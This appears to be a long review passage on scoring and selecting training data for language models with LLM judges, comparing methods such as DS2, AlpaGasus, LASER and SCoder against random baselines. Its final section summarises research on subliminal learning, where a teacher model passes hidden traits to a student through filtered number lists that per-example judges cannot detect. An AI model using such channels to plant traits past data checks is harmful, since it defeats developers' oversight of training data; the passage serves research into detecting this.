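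Pang and colleagues acknowledge that one word can reverse the meaning of a text. They argue that correctness counts for less because their ratings also cover rarity and informativeness, and that averaging over the whole pool reduces the effect of a few unsuitable groups. They also cite earlier work on images, in which a related method still beat its competitors when 20% of the examples violated the assumption. They suggest that better embeddings could also help, although switching to another embedding model changed their matrices little.

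The first reply is reasonable for their rubric, since two nearly identical questions are probably equally rare and informative, but it doesn't justify the method for a rating of correctness. The point about averaging applies to the matrix, but DS2 also uses neighbours to decide which individual scores to change, and errors in those decisions don't average out. Some of the published corrections show how little correctness counts. Mistral gave a 5 to an answer that added suitable punctuation to a sentence, and DS2 lowered the score to 1. The answer was fine, but the task was simple. *AgenticMath* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) still reuses the correction in a pipeline for mathematics problems, where changing one digit can make a solution wrong.

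The assumption that errors are independent can also fail. A judge that overlooks repeated values will give a whole group of similar programs the same inflated rating, and DS2 would count that agreement as evidence that the ratings are correct. The method can therefore find scattered errors, but not the shared ones that do the most harm in training.

### Rare faults and false alarms

A judge can be accurate on both sound and faulty examples and still be wrong about most of the examples it flags as faulty. *When Evaluators Cry Wolf* (Rohlfs, Vergara Bosse and colleagues, 2026) describes how a team at MagicSchool, which makes AI tools for teachers and students, dealt with this problem in 21 automatic evaluators, each of which looks for one kind of fault in the tools' output. On 2,482 invented test cases, the evaluators raised 4,002 flags, of which 24 were right. Their precision, the share of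 flags that are right, was 0.6%.

The cause is mostly arithmetic. If a share π of examples is faulty, the judge flags a share s of the faulty ones and a share f of the sound ones, then

precision = πs / (πs + (1 − π)f).

The 21 evaluators gave about 52,000 verdicts on the test cases. They raised false alarms in 7.6% of them, which may sound tolerable, but true flags made up only 0.05%. The table applies the formula to a pool of 100,000 examples and a judge that flags 90% of faulty examples and 5% of sound ones:

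| Faulty at the start | Faulty examples flagged | Sound examples flagged | Precision | Faulty after discarding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 18,000 | 4,000 | 82% | 2.6% |
| 1% | 900 | 4,950 | 15% | 0.11% |
| 0.1% | 90 | 4,995 | 1.8% | 0.01% |

The MagicSchool team made three changes. It chose a judge model for each evaluator separately, rewrote the rubrics to fail only clear and serious faults, and for most evaluators ran the judge several times and raised a flag only if every run failed the case. After these changes, the number of flags fell to 88, of which 43 were right (49% precision). The evaluators also caught all 570 cases that the team had written as blatant failures.

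Rohlfs and colleagues acknowledge several weaknesses in the comparison. They checked all the later flags by hand but used fixed rules to check part of the earlier set, and they tuned the evaluators on the same cases they report. They also didn't test the three changes separately. The blatant failures don't show how many subtle faults the new evaluators miss.

Requiring several runs to agree works well if their errors are independent. If all three runs had to flag an example, the judge in the table would flag 0.05³ = 0.0125% of sound examples and 0.9³ = 73% of faulty ones. In the pool with 1% faulty examples, this would reduce false alarms from 4,950 to 12 and raise precision to 98%. But if half of the false alarms come from a misreading that the judge repeats every time, 2,475 remain after any number of runs.

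MagicSchool needed high precision because an analyst has to investigate each flag. Precision can matter less to a developer who discards training examples. In the pool with 1% faulty examples, a single run discards more than five sound examples for each faulty one, but it removes 90% of the faulty examples and only 5% of the sound ones. Requiring three runs to agree would keep almost all the sound examples but leave 271 faulty ones in the pool instead of 100. A single run is probably better for a developer with millions of candidates, and three runs for one with a few thousand examples written by experts.

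Low precision matters more if the developer does anything with the flagged examples besides discarding them. Because most of the flagged code is sound, programmers paid to repair it would mostly work on code that needs no repair, and a model trained to treat it as bad answers would mostly learn to avoid good ones.

False alarms are also more harmful if they fall mainly on one kind of example, such as solutions that use recursion (a function that calls itself). A developer can check for this by comparing the discarded examples with the whole pool and running tests on a sample of any kind that the judge rejects unusually often.

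## Experiments that train models on the selected data

A judge can agree with programmers and unit tests and still choose examples that barely improve the target model. To measure how much the scores help in training, researchers select equal-sized sets of examples from one pool by several rules, fine-tune a fresh copy of the same model on each set, and compare the copies on benchmarks. The highest-scored examples beat a random sample for some judges but not for others, and many of the experiments lack the controls needed to explain why.

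### What a fair comparison needs

The essential control is a random sample of the same size as the selected data, because a small training set can beat a large one for reasons unrelated to quality. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Reclaiming Low-Quality Instruction Data with Rule-Guided LLM Reconstruction*, fine-tuned Mistral 7B on 123,786 low-scoring examples, and the model averaged 45.7 on five benchmarks. Fine-tuning on 54,888 of those examples, chosen at random, gave 48.3. For Llama 3.1 8B, the averages were 51.8 with the full set and 54.7 with the random sample. If the full set had been the only baseline, even a rule that selected examples at random would have appeared to work.

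Training time may be part of the reason. With the same batch size and number of epochs (passes through the data), a larger set means more updates to the model, which can overwrite what it already knew. Mistral's score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, was 59.7 before fine-tuning, 52.8 after training on the random sample and 47.5 after training on the full low-scored set. Using selections of equal size, trained for the same number of epochs, avoids this difference in training time.

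Equal numbers of examples can still hide unequal amounts of text, so a second control selects the longest responses. Suppose a judge's score correlates with length at 0.6, and length correlates with training value at 0.5. A score that contained nothing useful beyond length would then correlate with training value at 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3 and would beat random selection, although counting words would work better and cost nothing. If the score's measured correlation with training value is 0.4, the correlation that remains after removing the influence of length is only

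(0.4 − 0.3)/√((1 − 0.6²)(1 − 0.5²)) = 0.14.

Chance is the third thing to control. Xia, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Data Selection at Scale*, drew five random samples of 10,000 examples from a pool of about a million and fine-tuned two models on each. Average benchmark scores ranged from 57.0 to 59.3 for Qwen2 7B and from 51.6 to 54.0 for Llama 3 8B, with standard deviations of 0.8 and 0.9 points. If scores under other selection rules vary as much, the difference between two single runs has a standard deviation of about 1.2 points, so a lead of less than two points is weak evidence that one rule is better. Detecting a true one-point gain 80% of the time would take about twelve runs per rule.

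Scores on a single benchmark vary more than averages across benchmarks. Llama's HumanEval scores for the five random samples ranged from 42.1% to 49.0%. This 6.9-point range is larger than the effect of removing SCoder's scoring step, which lowered its HumanEval score by 6.4 points.

### AlpaGasus and later results in favour of scores

The best-known success is *AlpaGasus* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2023), which used ChatGPT to rate the accuracy of all 52,002 responses in the Alpaca collection from 0 to 5 and kept the 9,229 examples that scored at least 4.5. A threshold of 4.0 would have kept about 39,000, so more than half the collection scored at least 4.0 but below 4.5. A model trained on the larger selection was only about as good as one trained on all of Alpaca.

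They fine-tuned two sizes of LLaMA on the selected examples, on a random sample of the same size and on the whole collection:

| Benchmark | 7B, random | 7B, selected | 7B, all | 13B, random | 13B, selected | 13B, all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BBH (reasoning) | 31.89 | 33.76 | 33.01 | 38.60 | 38.92 | 38.67 |
| DROP (reading) | 25.88 | 26.03 | 25.87 | 33.40 | 34.40 | 33.84 |
| HumanEval (code) | 11.59 | 12.20 | 11.69 | 15.24 | 15.86 | 15.74 |
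| MMLU (knowledge) | 36.93 | 38.78 | 40.86 | 44.98 | 46.12 | 47.89 |

Training on the selected examples beat training on random ones in all eight comparisons, by an average of 1.1 points for the smaller model and 0.8 for the larger. On HumanEval, the lead is one problem. The eight wins are weaker evidence than they seem, because one unlucky random sample could lower all four results for a model. On MMLU, training on the selected examples scored about two points lower than training on the full collection.

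The difference was clearer in open-ended answers. GPT-4 preferred the selected-data models to both the random-sample models and those trained on all of Alpaca. Three people compared the 13B selected-data model with the one trained on all of Alpaca on 160 prompts. The majority preferred the selected-data model on 63, the other on 33 and neither on 64. A split this uneven would be very unlikely if people had no real preference. But the three people did not evaluate the random-sample model, and the model trained on all of Alpaca was trained for nearly six times as many updates.

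Later methods have also beaten random selection by about three points. Meta-rater's learned weights did so in pre-training. In the DS2 experiments, selecting data by GPT-4o-mini's uncorrected ratings gave a similar gain for Llama 3.1 8B but hardly helped the older Llama 2 7B.

Yang and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini rate 300,932 examples, corrected the ratings with DS2, and compared training on the high-scored and low-scored examples. Training on the 131,247 examples with scores from 3 to 5 gave an average of 50.3 for Mistral and 56.0 for Llama, each more than four points above the low-scored set. The scores therefore seem to separate better material from worse. However, the low-scored set was also missing about 46,000 examples whose format mattered, such as code and tables, so the two sets differ in more than their scores. Training on all 300,932 examples gave 48.7 for Mistral and 56.8 for Llama,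 averaged over two runs. Discarding more than half the pool did little harm, but it did not clearly improve either model.

### Large pools

Most selection methods proved themselves by picking about 10,000 examples from a pool of one or two hundred thousand. Ivison, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Large-Scale Data Selection for Instruction Tuning*, tested whether they still work in a pool of 5.8 million. They did not test a language-model judge. Their methods measure how hard a response is for the model to predict (its loss), how much the instruction helps the model predict it (IFD), or how similar an example is to a few sample questions and answers from the target task. For each of seven tasks, they selected 10,000 examples and fine-tuned Llama 2 7B. The table shows average results:

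| Selection rule | Pool of 200,000 | Pool of 5.8 million |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 40.9 | 40.7 |
| Random, balanced across sources | 42.2 | 41.1 |
| Highest loss | 34.2 | 30.4 |
| Middling loss | 39.4 | 38.9 |
| IFD | 38.7 | 35.8 |
| Similarity, NV-Embed | 42.7 | 41.6 |
| Similarity, GTR | 42.1 | 46.4 |
| Similarity, the model's own activations (RDS+) | 46.4 | 50.5 |

Four of the six methods did worse with the larger pool. The declines for highest loss and IFD were larger than the decline for balanced random selection, but those for middling loss and NV-Embed were not.

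A larger pool can hurt when a few worthless examples get extreme scores. If score and training value followed a joint normal distribution, a larger pool could only help, because the developer could be choosier. But suppose 0.2% of examples are garbled text with a very high loss. The smaller pool then contains 400 of them, which fill 4% of the 10,000 places. The larger pool contains 11,600, which is enough to fill every place.

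A judge's integer ratings would probably fail differently. If 5% of examples get the top rating, the smaller pool has exactly enough of them to fill 10,000 places. In the larger pool, 290,000 examples tie for those places, so the larger pool brings no benefit unless something else breaks the ties. The top group would also include any kinds of examples that the judge consistently overrates.

RDS+ had an advantage over a rubric that describes quality in general, because its selection was based on examples of the tasks in the final test. When Ivison and colleagues replaced those examples with general chatbot questions and used RDS+ to choose one training set for all seven tasks, it still did well with Llama 2, scoring 50.4 against 47.5 for balanced random selection. With Llama 3.1 and a different data pool, the same substitution scored 67.3, far below the 74.7 of random selection.

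Their compute estimates also suggest comparing selection with training on the whole pool, a control that studies of judges usually omit. A model with N parameters needs about 2N operations to read a token and 6N to train on it. A judge with 70 billion parameters thus uses 140 billion operations to read each token, while training a 7-billion-parameter model on that token for two epochs takes 84 billion. Selecting a tenth of a pool with such a judge would take more compute than training on the whole pool. A small scorer needs less compute, and reusing the scores spreads the compute over several models, but a developer who plans to use the scores once should make this comparison.

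The experiments by Xia and colleagues include one method that does use ratings. In SelectIT, a model rates each example from 1 to 5 under several prompts, and the method adjusts the ratings for the model's confidence. The raters were small models, including the ones that Xia and colleagues then trained. The pools were OpenHermes, with about a million examples, and the 440,000 English conversations in WildChat. All rows except the last use 10,000 examples:

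| Selection rule | Qwen2, OpenHermes | Llama 3, OpenHermes | Qwen2, WildChat | Llama 3, WildChat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random, average of five runs | 58.11 | 53.00 | 59.16 | 53.35 |
| SelectIT | 57.99 | 51.79 | 58.72 | 51.15 |
| Longest within each topic cluster | 58.20 | 56.23 | 58.58 | 55.51 |
| No selection | 59.73 | 57.17 | 61.65 | 54.58 |

SelectIT scored below the random average all four times. None of the six methods tested was significantly better than random selection. The table is better evidence than the significance test, which is weak because it appears to pool results from benchmarks with typical scores ranging from about 35% to 80%. Differences that large can hide a gain of two points.

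Xia and colleagues left out stronger external judges such as GPT-4 because of the cost of rating a million examples. That reason is much weaker now that Li, Lan and colleagues have filtered tens of millions of questions and answers with two large open models. Their experiment comes closest to testing strong judges at this scale, but it compared filtered data with unfiltered data, not with a random sample of the same size.

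### The longest responses

In the table, choosing long responses raised Llama 3's scores by two to three points and made little difference to Qwen2's. Xia and colleagues suggest that weaker base models benefit most from long texts. Their method first clusters the pool by topic, so some of the gain may come from better topic coverage.

*Long Is More for Alignment* (2024) applies the idea to Alpaca and keeps the 1,000 examples with the longest responses. Evaluators consistently preferred the resulting model to one trained on LIMA's 1,000 hand-picked examples. Answer length alone does not explain this preference. Judges such as GPT-4 may favour long answers, but the paper found that the two models write answers of similar length, even though LIMA's training responses are more than twice as long as the selected Alpaca responses. Length is harder to rule out in the comparison with AlpaGasus, whose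 training examples and answers are both shorter than those of the long-response model.

Selecting by length can also fail badly. When Yang and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 on the longest responses from their low-scored examples, it averaged 57.0, its highest average for any selection method on that set. Mistral trained on the same responses averaged 42.7, against 48.3 with random examples. Its MMLU score dropped to 25.4%, about what guessing among four options would give, probably because the model had stopped giving answers in the form the test expects.

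### Filtering problems and answers

A developer who has generated 150,000 problems has a further option, which is to use them all. Seegmiller, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *FLAMES*, compared this option with several filters for synthetic mathematics data. A model wrote three solutions to each problem. Some filters kept a problem only if the solutions agreed on the answer, and others asked a model whether the problem was solvable. They fine-tuned DeepSeek-Math 7B on each result, first with everything that the filter kept and then with 45,000 examples from each. The scores are averages over two mathematics benchmarks:

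| Filter | Problems kept | Score with all of them | Score with 45,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three solutions agree | 45,000 | 69.7 | 69.7 |
| Solvable, first solution | 70,000 | 71.2 | 69.4 |
| Solvable, solution with the highest reward-model score | 70,000 | 71.2 | 69.6 |
| At least two solutions agree | 90,000 | 72.0 | 69.1 |
| None, first solution | 150,000 | 73.0 | 69.6 |
| None, majority solution where there is one | 150,000 | 73.7 | 69.8 |

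At equal size, the model trained on the most strictly filtered data scored 0.1 points higher than the one trained on unfiltered data. Without the size limit, models did better when the filters removed less. Every run lasted five epochs, so models trained on more examples also had more updates. The third column therefore exaggerates the value of more data for a developer with a fixed training budget. The last column, which does not have this problem, shows no sign that the faulty solutions did much harm.

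Seegmiller and colleagues point out that filters can also remove legitimate problems, especially hard ones. Three solutions to an easy problem usually agree, so filtering for agreement makes the training set easier as well as more accurate. A correctness rating could do the same if the judge gives lower ratings to solutions that are hard for it to follow. Keeping the best of several candidates for each problem or snippet avoids part of this loss, because each one stays represented in the training set. The best score in the table comes from this kind of rule.

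### Dropping or rewriting

A low-scoring example may be worthless, or it may contain a useful idea and just have bad variable names. In *Rewriting Pre-Training Data Boosts LLM Performance in Math and Code*, Fujii, Tajima and colleagues (2025) compared discarding low-scoring Python files with improving them. The files were for pre-training, not instruction tuning. In every experiment, they continued training Llama 3.1 8B on about 50 billion tokens and changed only the code, which made up 16% of the text.

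| Step | What it does | Gain on HumanEval and HumanEval+ |
|---|---|---|
| Linter filter | Drops files that score below 7 out of 10 in an automatic style check | More than 1 point |
| Judge filter | Also drops files that Llama 3.3 70B rates below 6 out of 10 | Less than 1 point |
| First rewrite, instead of the judge filter | Has the same model improve names, structure and error handling | 7–9 points |
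| Second rewrite | Makes the code self-contained and more efficient | A further 5–6 points |

The judge's ten criteria came from a style guide and included readability, modularity and naming. A linter checks some of the same things with very little computation, so the judge could add little. Judging whether the code solves a problem might have added more. Rewriting took only 1.22 times as much computation as scoring, and Fujii and colleagues dropped the scoring step and used rewriting instead.

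The gains from rewriting came partly from the larger model's own programming, not just from repairs to the original files. The model, which has 70 billion parameters, chose better algorithms and replaced trivial snippets with instructive ones, and the smaller model learned from these changes. This is no disadvantage to a developer who wants a better model, but the original files may have needed less repair than the result suggests.

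Yang and colleagues tried to rebuild instruction examples. Their system takes two or more low-scored examples, works out how their subjects are related, and has GPT-4o-mini merge them into a new question and answer. Further calls check whether the question is complete and the answer addresses it, and send failures back with specific instructions for repair. From the 123,786 low-scored examples it made 54,888 new ones:

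| Training data | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Random low-scored examples | 48.3 | 54.7 |
| Low-scored examples, rewritten one at a time | 46.1 | 52.7 |
| Low-scored examples, merged without checks | 45.6 | 51.9 |
| Low-scored examples, merged with checks and repair | 52.2 | 57.4 |
| All high-scored examples | 50.3 | 56.0 |

Simple rewriting did worse than leaving the examples unchanged, the opposite of the result with the Python files. The full procedure beat even the high-scored examples. For Llama, however, it was only 0.4 points ahead of choosing the longest low-scored responses, which requires no calls to a model. The averages for the merged examples come from two runs, and most of the others come from one. Yang and colleagues did not put high-scored or randomly chosen examples through the same procedure, so the gain could come from GPT-4o-mini's new writing, regardless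 of how the original examples scored.

In a manual check of 30 rebuilt examples, only 18 had an answer that was faithful and consistent, and only 14 passed all five criteria. Yet the rebuilt examples trained better models than examples that the judge had rated highly. The system excludes code, tables and mathematics that depends on exact notation, so it cannot repair a faulty program such as the second-largest function. A developer could instead send the code back to a model along with the test it fails.

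### Accurate judges and useful judges

If faulty examples can be useful, a more accurate judge is not necessarily more useful. *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested the link between a judge's accuracy and its usefulness in reinforcement learning. A judge checked a small model's answers to medical and scientific questions against a rubric, and the model learned from the resulting rewards. In one version the judge gave a yes or no on each criterion, and in the other a rating from 0 to 10. A majority vote of three stronger models supplied the correct verdicts.

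With GPT-OSS-20B as the judge, the ratings were less accurate than the yes-or-no verdicts in all four settings, but training with the ratings produced the better model in seven of eight comparisons. With a weaker judge, it did so in only three of eight. The ratings probably helped because they produce fewer ties. The training algorithm updates the model based on differences in reward among eight answers to the same question. If six of the eight get the same reward, 15 of the 28 possible pairs are tied and provide no training signal.

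Ties matter for the same reason when a developer picks the best of fifteen candidate programs. If a judge only labels each program as working or not, the developer has to choose at random among the working ones, even if every label is correct. A judge that makes occasional mistakes but also rates degrees of quality may lead to a better choice. The always-correct judge is preferable for a filter that only has to keep out faulty code.

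Accuracy and usefulness did fall together in another part of the experiment. Judging all criteria in one call lowered accuracy in seven of eight settings, and the resulting models did better than those from separate calls in only six of 16 comparisons. Zhang, Li and colleagues also found that asking the judge for its verdict before its explanation produced the best models in 12 of 16 settings. SCoder's prompt requires the explanation first. The grader that scored the finished models, GPT-OSS-120B, belongs to the same family as the better judge, so some of the measured improvement may reflect shared preferences.

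### Correlations across released datasets

Researchers can test whether published datasets with higher average ratings train better models, without making new selections. *OpenDataArena* (2025), from a team at the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, reports more than 600 training runs on over 120 datasets. It compares the results with dozens of measures of the data, including a judge's ratings for aspects such as clarity and correctness. The judge gives these ratings as integers, all in one call and without explaining them, according to the project's guide, *LLM-as-Judge Evaluation*.

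The strongest predictor was the average length of a dataset's responses, rather than any rating. Length had a rank correlation of 0.81 with results in mathematics but −0.29 in code. Question clarity had a correlation of −0.51 in mathematics. Ratings of the question and answer together, such as correctness, generally had positive correlations.

We cannot conclude that clear questions are harmful, because the datasets also differ in many other ways, including the model that wrote the answers, the year and the number of examples, which ranges from 800 to 1.25 million. The long responses in mathematics come largely from recent collections of step-by-step reasoning, such as OpenThoughts3, whose responses average more than 14,000 tokens. For datasets with long reasoning, the team also trained Qwen2.5 with ten times the learning rate and eight times the maximum text length. Those settings could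 therefore explain part of the correlation with length.

The datasets are also not independent, because many reuse the same sources. Some contain test questions. *OpenDataArena* traces two benchmarks in its own suite, Omni-MATH and LiveCodeBench, to collections that developers use for training. Like SCoder's regression, these correlations compare averages of whole datasets, so they may not show which examples within a dataset are better. An experiment that selects different examples from one pool avoids nearly all of these problems.

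The training results are more informative, particularly about how well the value of data carries over to a new model. The team ranked 23 datasets by how well Qwen2.5 performed after training on them, then did the same with Qwen3. The two rankings correlated at 0.90 in mathematics, 0.35 in science, 0.28 in code and −0.32 for general tasks. One collection of GPT-4o's mathematics answers ranked first on general tasks for Qwen2.5 and twentieth for Qwen3. Developers who fit weights to one generation of models may therefore need to refit them for the next, especially for code. *Closing the Data Loop* (2026) uses the leaderboard's training results, rather than the ratings, to decide how to build new datasets, two of which outperform strong open collections.

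### Why the results differ

A filter adds less when the pool contains few faulty examples. Suppose a judge passes 90% of sound examples and 20% of faulty ones. If a fifth of the pool is faulty, filtering reduces that share to about 5%. If only 2% is faulty, filtering reduces it to about 0.5%, a change that few benchmarks could detect. Alpaca's answers came from an early model and contained many errors, so AlpaGasus had many bad examples to remove. Scores should help less in a pool that has already passed a linter or a set of unit tests.

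The benefit of selection depends on how much data the developer could otherwise train on. If the budget allows only 10,000 examples, the alternative is a random 10,000, and even a modest correlation between score and training value helps. If the budget allows the whole pool, the selected examples also have to make up for the discarded ones. In the FLAMES experiment the filtered data did not make up for them, while the high-scored half of the pool used by Yang and colleagues performed about as well as the whole pool.

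The choice of benchmark can reverse a conclusion about which selection method is better. When Ivison and colleagues selected 326,000 examples for all seven tasks together, IFD gave the second-best result of any method on AlpacaEval, which measures how often a judge prefers a model's answers. It scored 57.4, against 43.2 for balanced random selection. On SQuAD, which tests short answers about a passage, IFD scored 17.0 and balanced random selection scored 87.9. This problem is most likely when one judge selects the data and a similar judge grades the finished model, because the model can learn the judge's preferences without becoming more capable.

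Whether a judge's preference for long answers helps or hurts also depends on the target model and the subject. Long responses improved Llama 3 but not Qwen2, and across datasets they were associated with better results in mathematics and worse results in code. With the same rubric and equally accurate ratings, a judge that favours thorough explanations could therefore select better data than random selection for a mathematics model but worse data for a programming model.

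## What scoring one example at a time leaves out

How useful an example is for training depends partly on the other examples in the training set and on the model being trained. A judge that rates examples one at a time has no information about the rest of the set, and usually none about the model being trained. Examples written by a model can also pass on traits of that model that no reader would find in the text.

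### Redundancy

Suppose a pool contains a hundred copies of a correct function that finds the second-largest value, differing only in variable names. A judge can rightly give every copy a 9. The first copy may teach the target model to handle repeated values, but the hundredth will add almost nothing. If a developer keeps the 1,000 best-scoring examples and all the copies are among them, a tenth of the training set teaches the same small lesson.

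DS2, the method that corrects ratings by comparing similar examples, also accounts for redundancy. Pang and colleagues compute the average similarity between an example's embedding and those of its nearest neighbours. The lower this similarity, the higher the example's "long-tail" score. DS2 selects examples in order of quality score, starting with those rated 5, until it has enough. It uses the long-tail score only to order examples with the same quality score, taking the most unusual first.

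Pang and colleagues also selected examples by the ratings alone, which makes it possible to see what the long-tail score added. Each cell gives the average benchmark score without it and then with it, using uncorrected ratings and 10,000 examples:

| Rater | Llama 3.1 8B | Mistral 7B | Llama 2 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 58.1, 60.2 | 50.1, 51.5 | 36.6, 36.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 58.1, 59.2 | 48.8, 50.0 | 35.9, 35.5 |
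| Mistral 7B | 58.7, 60.7 | 49.8, 51.4 | 35.2, 37.7 |

The long-tail score improved results in seven of nine cases, and the average gain across all nine was 1.2 points. DS2 gained slightly less, 0.8 points, from correcting the ratings.

Choosing examples by how unusual they are works poorly without the ratings. Pang and colleagues trained one copy of Llama 3.2 3B on the 10,000 most unusual examples of a dataset and another on the 10,000 least unusual. Training on the unusual examples gave better results for the Flan collection (46.3 against 43.9) but worse results for WizardLM (42.4 against 43.5) and Alpaca (41.7 against 44.0). An example can be far from its neighbours because it covers a rare subject or because it is garbled, and distance alone isn't enough to tell which.

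DS2 also compares each example with the whole pool, not with the examples it has already chosen. All hundred copies of the function would get a low long-tail score and go to the end of their group. DS2 might then drop every copy, although it would be best to keep one.

#### Quotas, clusters and a scorer for each type of task

LASER, a method from Mirza, Weber and Küch (2025), in *Stratified Selective Sampling for Instruction Tuning with Dedicated Scoring Strategy*, comes closer to keeping one copy. A small classifier first sorts the examples into seven types of task, such as mathematics, coding and factual questions. Each example then gets a quality score from a scorer suited to its type:

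- For mathematics, a model rates every step of the solution, and the lowest rating becomes the score, since one wrong step can ruin the answer.
- For code, a model judges whether the program works and writes an improved version. The score is the share of lines that stay the same, and LASER halves it if the program doesn't work.
- For writing and brainstorming, the score depends on how many of the instruction's requirements, such as a word limit, the response meets.
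- For the remaining types, LASER uses DEITA's general quality scorer.

A reviewing model could repair the faulty second-largest function by adding `nums = set(nums)` at the top. Five of the six lines in the repaired version are unchanged, a share of 0.83, and the score is 0.42. If the reviewer overlooked repeated values and changed nothing, the score would be 1. Such oversights are probably common, since the code scorer's verdicts were right for only 70% of 1,000 answers to LiveCodeBench problems.

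LASER multiplies quality by difficulty, which a separate model predicts from the results of 18 language models on other examples. It sets a quota for each type of task, divides the examples of that type into as many clusters as the quota has places, and takes the best example from each cluster. If a cluster's best example is weak, LASER instead takes a high-scoring example from elsewhere in the same type. Near-copies usually fall into the same cluster, so they compete for one place. The quotas also mean that LASER never has to compare a mathematics score with a coding score, which would be hard to justify when different scorers produce them.

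Mirza and colleagues selected 100,000 examples from a pool of 707,000 and fine-tuned five models. On average over 13 benchmarks, LASER's selection beat random selection, the longest responses, DEITA and the whole pool. It also beat selecting by the same scores without clusters and quotas, so the scores alone do not explain the result. Because that comparison removes clusters and quotas together, it cannot show which mattered more.

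The advantage disappeared when two types of task made up nearly all of the pool. LASER restored the balance between types, but the resulting model was no better than one trained on a random sample. The pool had so few examples of the other types that LASER may have filled their quotas with weak ones. Mirza and colleagues tested only one such pool.

### Fit to the target model

LASER's difficulty score reflects an average of 18 models, so it may not show how hard an example is for the one model a developer is training. A problem that half of those models fail to solve may be trivial for a strong target model and far too hard for a weak one. Harder examples also aren't clearly better. In *What Makes Good Instruction-Tuning Data?*, Han and Huang (2026) measured an example's value by how much it helps a model with related tasks when it appears in the prompt, and found that more difficult examples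 tended to help less.

#### SCoder's second filter

After its rating step, SCoder has a second filter, which estimates how training on an example would change a model. It uses the gradient, a list of numbers that gives how fast the loss on an example changes with each of the model's parameters. Write ∇l(d) for the gradient of example d. A small training step on d changes the parameters by −η∇l(d), where η is the learning rate. The loss on another example t then changes by approximately

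−η ∇l(t)·∇l(d).

If the two gradients point in similar directions, their product is positive, so training on d also lowers the loss on t. Ideally, t would come from the tasks the finished model has to perform. Zhang and colleagues had no benchmark that covered programming as a whole, so they used the examples written by GPT-4o. The influence of a candidate is

V(d) = cos(g(d), ḡ),

where g(d) is the candidate's gradient, in a compressed form, and ḡ is the average gradient of GPT-4o's examples. The cosine is 1 if the two have the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. The candidates with the highest values pass the filter.

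Suppose the model has two parameters and ḡ is (3, 4). A candidate with the gradient (4, 3) has an influence of (12 + 12)/(5 × 5) = 0.96, and one with the gradient (−4, 3) has an influence of 0. A candidate with the gradient (0.04, 0.03) also gets 0.96, although a step on it would change the model only a hundredth as much as a step on the first. The cosine ignores the size of the gradient, so the filter can't identify examples that are useless because the model has already learned them.

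Removing this filter hurt the final model more than removing the ratings did on every benchmark except HumanEval. Choosing the examples with the most predictable text, or those with the least predictable text, worked less well than using the filter.

These results support the filter but are weak evidence that it measures fit. The gradients came from Llama 3.1 8B, while the selected examples were used to train the synthesizers, and the final model was a version of DeepSeek-Coder. When Zhang and colleagues took the gradients from Llama 2 7B and 13B instead, the final model solved 68.4% and 69.2% of HumanEval, respectively, compared with 68.9% originally. A measure of fit to one model should depend more on which model supplies the gradients. The filter may mostly pick examples that resemble GPT-4o's.

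#### The most probable response

A simpler method uses the target model itself. Zhang, Dai and Peng (2025), in *The Best Instruction-Tuning Data are Those That Fit*, collect several responses to each instruction and keep the one to which the target model, before fine-tuning, assigns the highest probability. Scoring takes one forward pass per response. They argue that such responses teach the task while disturbing less of what the model learned in pretraining.

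They first tested this on about 80,000 problems in programming, mathematics and logic, using responses from several models and checking the final answers. All four target models did better when trained on the most probable responses than on those from Llama 3.1 405B, the strongest model that wrote responses. Llama 3.1 8B averaged 41.5 with the most probable responses and 38.8 with the 405B model's. A judge that preferred the strongest model's responses might therefore have chosen worse training data.

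The fairest test of the method is a second experiment with 350,400 instructions from two public collections, because it includes a random choice among the same responses:

| Response chosen for each instruction | Llama 3.1 8B | Mistral 7B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Least probable | 30.8 | 25.5 | 42.6 |
| Random | 32.8 | 28.1 | 46.1 |
| Most probable | 35.9 | 31.9 | 48.6 |

The published table labels the first row "Highest", but the experiment's description indicates that the row contains the least probable responses. The order is the same for all three models, and the most probable responses lead the random ones by 2.5 to 3.8 points.

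Taken to its limit, the rule would mean training a model on its own writing, which hurts performance. Zhang, Dai and Peng fine-tuned a model, had it write new solutions, and trained a fresh copy of the same base model on them. Llama 3.1 8B averaged 29.4 when trained this way and 36.8 when trained on the original solutions. They attribute the decline to a loss of variety.

A probable solution can also be wrong. A target model that tends to mishandle repeated values may well assign a higher probability to the faulty second-largest function than to the repaired one. The method therefore suits a developer who has already removed faulty solutions and has to choose among several good ones. In SCoder, for example, it could help choose between candidates with nearly equal quality scores, although those candidates can differ in their problems as well as their solutions.

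### Traits that do not show in the text

In 2025, Cloud and colleagues reported an effect they called subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the basic experiment. Researchers give one model, the teacher, a prompt saying that it loves cats, and have it continue lists of three-digit numbers. They discard every answer that contains anything except numbers and separators, then train a second model, the student, on the remaining lists without the cat prompt. When asked for its favourite animal, the student names cats much more often than it did before training.

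Nothing in these lists would lower a judge's ratings, since they contain no errors and no mention of animals. Part of the signal may not be present in any single list. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) replaced the teacher's numbers with random ones that had the same overall frequencies. In small Pythia models, 40–92% of the effect remained, and in OLMo models 5–36%. Frequencies are a property of the whole dataset, so rating the lists one at a time could not reveal them.

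#### The role of a shared base model

Cloud and colleagues found that the effect largely depended on the teacher and the student having the same base model. Tang and colleagues summarise Cloud and colleagues' theory as saying that if two models start from the same parameters, training one on the other's outputs moves it toward the other in general, even when the outputs are unrelated to the trait. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) supports a related explanation, in which a trait corresponds to a direction in a model's internal activations, and parts of that direction are specific to the model, so another model is less likely to pick them up.

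Later experiments confirm the effect but show that the condition is less strict. *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models* (2026) repeated the animal experiment with Qwen2.5 7B and got the same general result. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026) trained two students on the same million number lists from a Qwen teacher. The Qwen student named cats in 57–80% of its answers. The Llama student named them in only a few percent, but it had never done so in 1,000 answers before training. Tang and colleagues also found transfer between models with different starting parameters, training data and architecture, though it was usually much weaker.

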